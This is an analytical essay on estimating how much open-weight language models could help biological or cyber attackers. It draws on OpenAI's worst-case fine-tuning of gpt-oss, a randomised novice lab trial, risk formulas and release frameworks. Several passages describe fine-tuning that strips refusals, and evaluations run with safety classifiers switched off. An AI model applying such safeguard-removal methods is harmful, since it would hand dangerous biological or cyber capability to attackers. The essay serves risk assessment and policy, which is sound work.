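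Their main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level it calls High, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking on biology.

| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
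| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |

On four more biology tests, run with SecureBio, the trained gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. Kimi K2 came out too late for that comparison.

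Most of the improvement in biology came from stopping the model's refusals and from web browsing. On the long written answers, gpt-oss had scored about zero because it refused everything, and it rose to above the experts' score of roughly 20%. It remained worse than experts at finding faults in protocols, even though the team had made training data to address that weakness.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text. On professional-level challenges, the score rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and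 giving up too early, and a few hundred more hacking exercises did not fix these problems. The team did not run DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 on the cyber tests.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of open-weight models but would not advance it much. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. If anything, the comparison overstates gpt-oss's lead, because the other open-weight models got no further training. But the team may also have underestimated the most that gpt-oss could do with further training. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. The cyber results also became outdated quickly, as Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack once in ten runs about a year later.

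The results are hard to fit to a curve based on size. Even before the extra training, gpt-oss (about 120 billion total parameters) beat both DeepSeek R1 (671 billion) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) at troubleshooting unpublished protocols.

They also show a problem with using WMDP to measure modified models. The team included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions in the training material, so the resulting model's WMDP score would provide very little information. Anyone else who trains a model for biology can also include WMDP questions, deliberately or not.

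### Tools, reasoning and repeated attempts

The same model can score quite differently depending on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A projection therefore applies only to the kind of elicitation used to produce the scores it was fitted to.

Browsing gives a model facts that its parameters don't contain. This should help most with rare facts, which are also where larger models have their advantage, so browsing can partly substitute for size. The Llama-3.1 biology scores rose by about 7 points per tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a tool that adds $\Delta$ points is worth as much as multiplying the model's size by

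$$10^{\Delta/7}.$$

A gain of 5 points would match the effect of making the model about five times larger. The flatter the curve, the larger the increase in size needed to match the same gain, so where scores have nearly levelled off, a modest improvement in tools can matter more than a large increase in size.

Browsing rarely helped in the cyber tests. In 74% of cases gpt-oss did not try to browse, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The attacks depended on working through a problem, and there was often nothing to look up.

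A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This helps when a question requires a calculation or a combination of several facts, but much less when it depends on a fact the model never learned. WMDP's usual scoring doesn't let the model reason before answering, so it may understate what a reasoning model can work out. The gpt-oss study doesn't show by how much, because the team used the highest reasoning setting throughout.

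They also tried spending more computation by asking each question many times and taking the most common answer, but this did not raise the score on the tacit-knowledge test. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. Voting makes it right almost every time. But on questions where a wrong answer is the most common, voting makes it wrong almost every time, so the gains and losses can cancel over a whole test.

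Repeated attempts are more useful when the user can recognise a success, as a hacker usually can. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag set. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines, but is much less practical against a live system, where failed attempts can alert the defenders.

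An upper-boundary curve, fitted to the best of many modified models, captures only the gains that somebody has already found.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. We cannot tell from this result whether a beginner with o3 could do the laboratory work.

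*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use the internet without AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to choose their own materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones.

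The tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless laboratory virus. The core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people who could use language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who could not (6.6%).

This difference means very little, since two more successes in the first group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with language models and 18.8% without them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

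The separate tasks give somewhat better evidence. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the team divided the later tasks, all but the first, into a total of 22 smaller steps, the group with language models was ahead on 21 of them.

To use all of this information, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the pooled results. For a typical task of this kind, it gave an uplift of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), so people with language models would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without. The interval includes both a slight disadvantage and more than twice the success rate, though the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after the trial, partly because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight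 than a planned one.

The tasks also did not require participants to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one project, and the DNA assembly was easier than it often is in practice. Trained biologists might benefit more than novices, because they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

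### Why the language models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. This fits the explanation, since a video can show how to handle a pipette or what healthy cells look like. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a larger model with a higher WMDP score may not help novices much more.

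Another explanation is that the models' advice was often wrong. In the DNA assembly task, they frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations, and concludes that frequent incorrect advice was a barrier, as was a lack of tacit knowledge. Its summary graphic shows advice becoming more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, with a 2026 model choosing the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where an earlier one chose wrongly.

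The cell culture results support this second explanation. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore a weaker barrier than expected, at least for that task.

So 2026 models would probably help novices more than the models in the trial did, but we don't know how much more. Correct advice about DNA would remove one obstacle, but novices might then fail at the next step. We also don't know how much novices have improved at using language models. In the trial, people who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at cell culture.

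Novices gain far more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so some of the models' ability was lost in the conversation, even though the tasks involved no lab work.

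The same loss occurs in medicine. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a trial in which nearly 1,300 people had to identify an illness from a written scenario and decide what to do about it. Those using language models made no better decisions than those using searches or their own judgement, although the models do very well on medical exams. Participants often did not know what information the model needed.

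The laboratory trial compared people with and without access to a group of strong models, but it did not compare weaker models with stronger ones. It therefore gives only one point on a curve of uplift against test score, which is not enough to estimate how much uplift would increase if WMDP accuracy rose from 85% to 94%.

### From achievement to harm

Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information from a model as "one small step" towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, then design, build and test the biological agent, turn it into a weapon, and release it. Guerra says attackers face technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout this process.

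A simple formula shows how uplift at one stage affects the whole:

$$R = n \times p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 \times h$$

Here $R$ is the expected harm, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $h$ is the average harm from a successful one. The four probabilities are the chances of getting through each stage, given success at the earlier ones. Suppose they are 20%, 5%, 10% and 50%. An attempt then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. If a model doubles the chance of building the agent, from 5% to 10%, the chance of success also doubles, to 1 in 1,000.

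These numbers are invented, but they show why the same uplift can matter a great deal or hardly at all. If suppliers refused every suspicious order for DNA and the attacker had no other source, the first probability would be close to zero, and better advice on the later stages would barely change the risk. But a model could also increase $n$ by making an attack look feasible, or $h$ by helping somebody choose a worse pathogen, and a laboratory trial measures neither effect.

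In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that human-caused outbreaks would become about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. In the formula, a fivefold improvement at one stage would multiply the risk by five. The forecasters' figure may be lower because of the other barriers, or because many people who could cause an outbreak already have the skills. Their forecast is a judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

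### Marginal risk and worst-case capability

Even a fairly dangerous model may add little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that evaluators should judge openness by its marginal risk, the amount by which releasing an open-weight model raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning for gpt-oss. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release.

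Marginal risk seems the right measure for a single release decision, because withholding one model does not remove the others. But there is a strong case for giving more weight to the worst-case capability of the model itself, because a developer cannot recall published weights. Users will also find better tools and training methods after the release, so the model may soon exceed the highest capability that testers found beforehand.

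Small marginal risks can also add up. Suppose that each of ten releases scores 2 points higher on a hazard test than the best open-weight model before it. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk, although together they would have raised the best open-weight score by 20 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

The choice of baseline can also hide risk. Open-weight models usually trail closed ones by several months, so most new open-weight releases will look unremarkable next to the best closed model. But a closed model's developer can monitor and ban users, so an attacker may get far less help from the model than it could provide. The fair comparison is with the help an attacker could actually get.

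For very large models, by contrast, cost tends to reduce the risk. Tse and colleagues, who wrote the risk framework for Concordia AI and Z.ai, point out that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. That concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. This protection is limited, because one such group can publish a modified copy, and others then need only the hardware to run it.

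A developer needs both the marginal comparison, to judge what one release changes, and an absolute limit, to keep many small increases from adding up to too much risk. Projections are more useful for applying the limit, because they estimate the level that successive releases are likely to reach.

### The anticipated safety gap

Tse and colleagues ask developers to estimate a planned model's "anticipated safety gap" before training begins, meaning how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They want developers to use this estimate when choosing the model's size and deciding how much to invest in safety training. They argue that the gap widens with scale, and the only evidence they cite is FAR.AI's study of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5.

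That study gives good reason to plan for the model without safeguards, since removing them left WMDP accuracy almost unchanged at every model size. The evidence that the gap will keep widening is much weaker. It comes from two families of dense models with at most 405 billion parameters, and the gap in the Llama series narrowed between 8B and 70B.

The gap also cannot exceed WMDP accuracy. In biology, that limit is 0.85 for Llama-3.1 405B and would be 0.94, about a tenth higher, for a dense ten-trillion-parameter model with the 94% accuracy projected earlier. The measured Llama gap could grow from 0.65 to near 0.94, but much of that growth would have to come from changes in compliance rather than added knowledge. Chemistry and cybersecurity leave more room for growth in knowledge.

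More fundamentally, a small gap need not mean a safe model. Qwen-2.5 1.5B had almost no gap, but only because its safeguards were weak. A developer could shrink the gap by doing less safety training, without making anyone safer. The useful number for planning is the model's capability without safeguards, preferably an upper estimate that allows for tools and further training.

Elsewhere in the framework, Tse and colleagues do focus on that number. They call worst-case testing a necessary step before any open-weight release, and say that developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it. The result places the model in one of three zones:

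- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because even modified versions would pose an acceptable risk.
- In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, for example by starting with approved researchers.
- In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

They also recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change in training data, post-training, tools or how the model is released. Under that rule, GLM-5.3 would have needed new tests even though it is the same size as GLM-5.2.

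Few developers seem to evaluate open-weight models in a way that suits the models' particular risks. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed evaluation practices for such models in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all of criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none. A forecaster who wants to fit a curve to worst-case scores rather than ordinary ones will therefore probably find very few.

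### Forecasting uplift from earlier human studies

A trial like the one by Hong and colleagues takes months, and by the time it ends, developers have released newer models. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using earlier trials to forecast the uplift from a new model. They define uplift as

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with the model}}{\text{performance of people without it}}$$

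and suggest a regression of the form

$$U \sim \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n.$$

Each $B$ is the model's score on a public benchmark, and each $\beta$ describes how uplift changes with that score. Once researchers have fitted the formula, they can estimate a new model's uplift from its benchmark results and run human trials only as spot checks or on models whose estimated uplift exceeds a set limit.

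Linking a hazard curve to what people can do would require data that hardly exist yet. Researchers would have to measure the uplift from many models of different ability, using the same task, similar participants and the same kind of control group. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine earlier evaluations of harmful tasks, but only five come with an uplift ratio. Those five contain nine ratios in total, all for biology. Two of the evaluations without a ratio are Meta's for Llama 3, so the model family behind FAR.AI's main hazard curve has no published ratio to plot.

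The most promising series of uplift measurements comes from Anthropic. On a task about reconstructing a virus, uplift rose from 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but three points are too few, as they were for the Llama backtest. The ratios also vary between studies. On drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, the evaluation published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1, while a later evaluation on a similar task gave only 1.5 for the same model.

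Collecting better data would be expensive. The laboratory trial had 153 participants and could not reliably detect a doubling of the odds, so testing ten models at that scale would take more than 1,500 people and produce ten imprecise data points. Written planning exercises cost less, but they leave out the stage where most of the laboratory participants failed.

The ratio $U$ is also unreliable when few people succeed without the model, because a handful of results can change it enormously. If nobody succeeds without the model, $U$ is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite value as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. That is a sensible warning, but a regression can't use infinite values, even though those cases may matter most.

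Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to measure uplift on a safer substitute and show that it predicts uplift on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that the substitute predicts results on similar tasks, but the standard they propose is low. They recommend in one place that it account for at least 25% of the variation in performance, but in their more detailed procedure they accept a correlation of 0.25, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

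For a model that doesn't exist yet, even the benchmark scores in the formula would be projections. If each additional percentage point on a biology test raised $U$ by 0.05, the 95% interval of 87% to 97% for the ten-trillion-parameter Llama would give an uplift forecast spanning a range of 0.5, before counting any uncertainty in the 0.05.

The benchmarks must also leave room for scores to rise. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in such tests are no longer informative, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. WMDP's biology questions would therefore predict risk poorly for the largest models. Scores can rise at most 15 points above Llama-3.1 405B's, so they could stay almost level while models became much more useful to someone in a laboratory.
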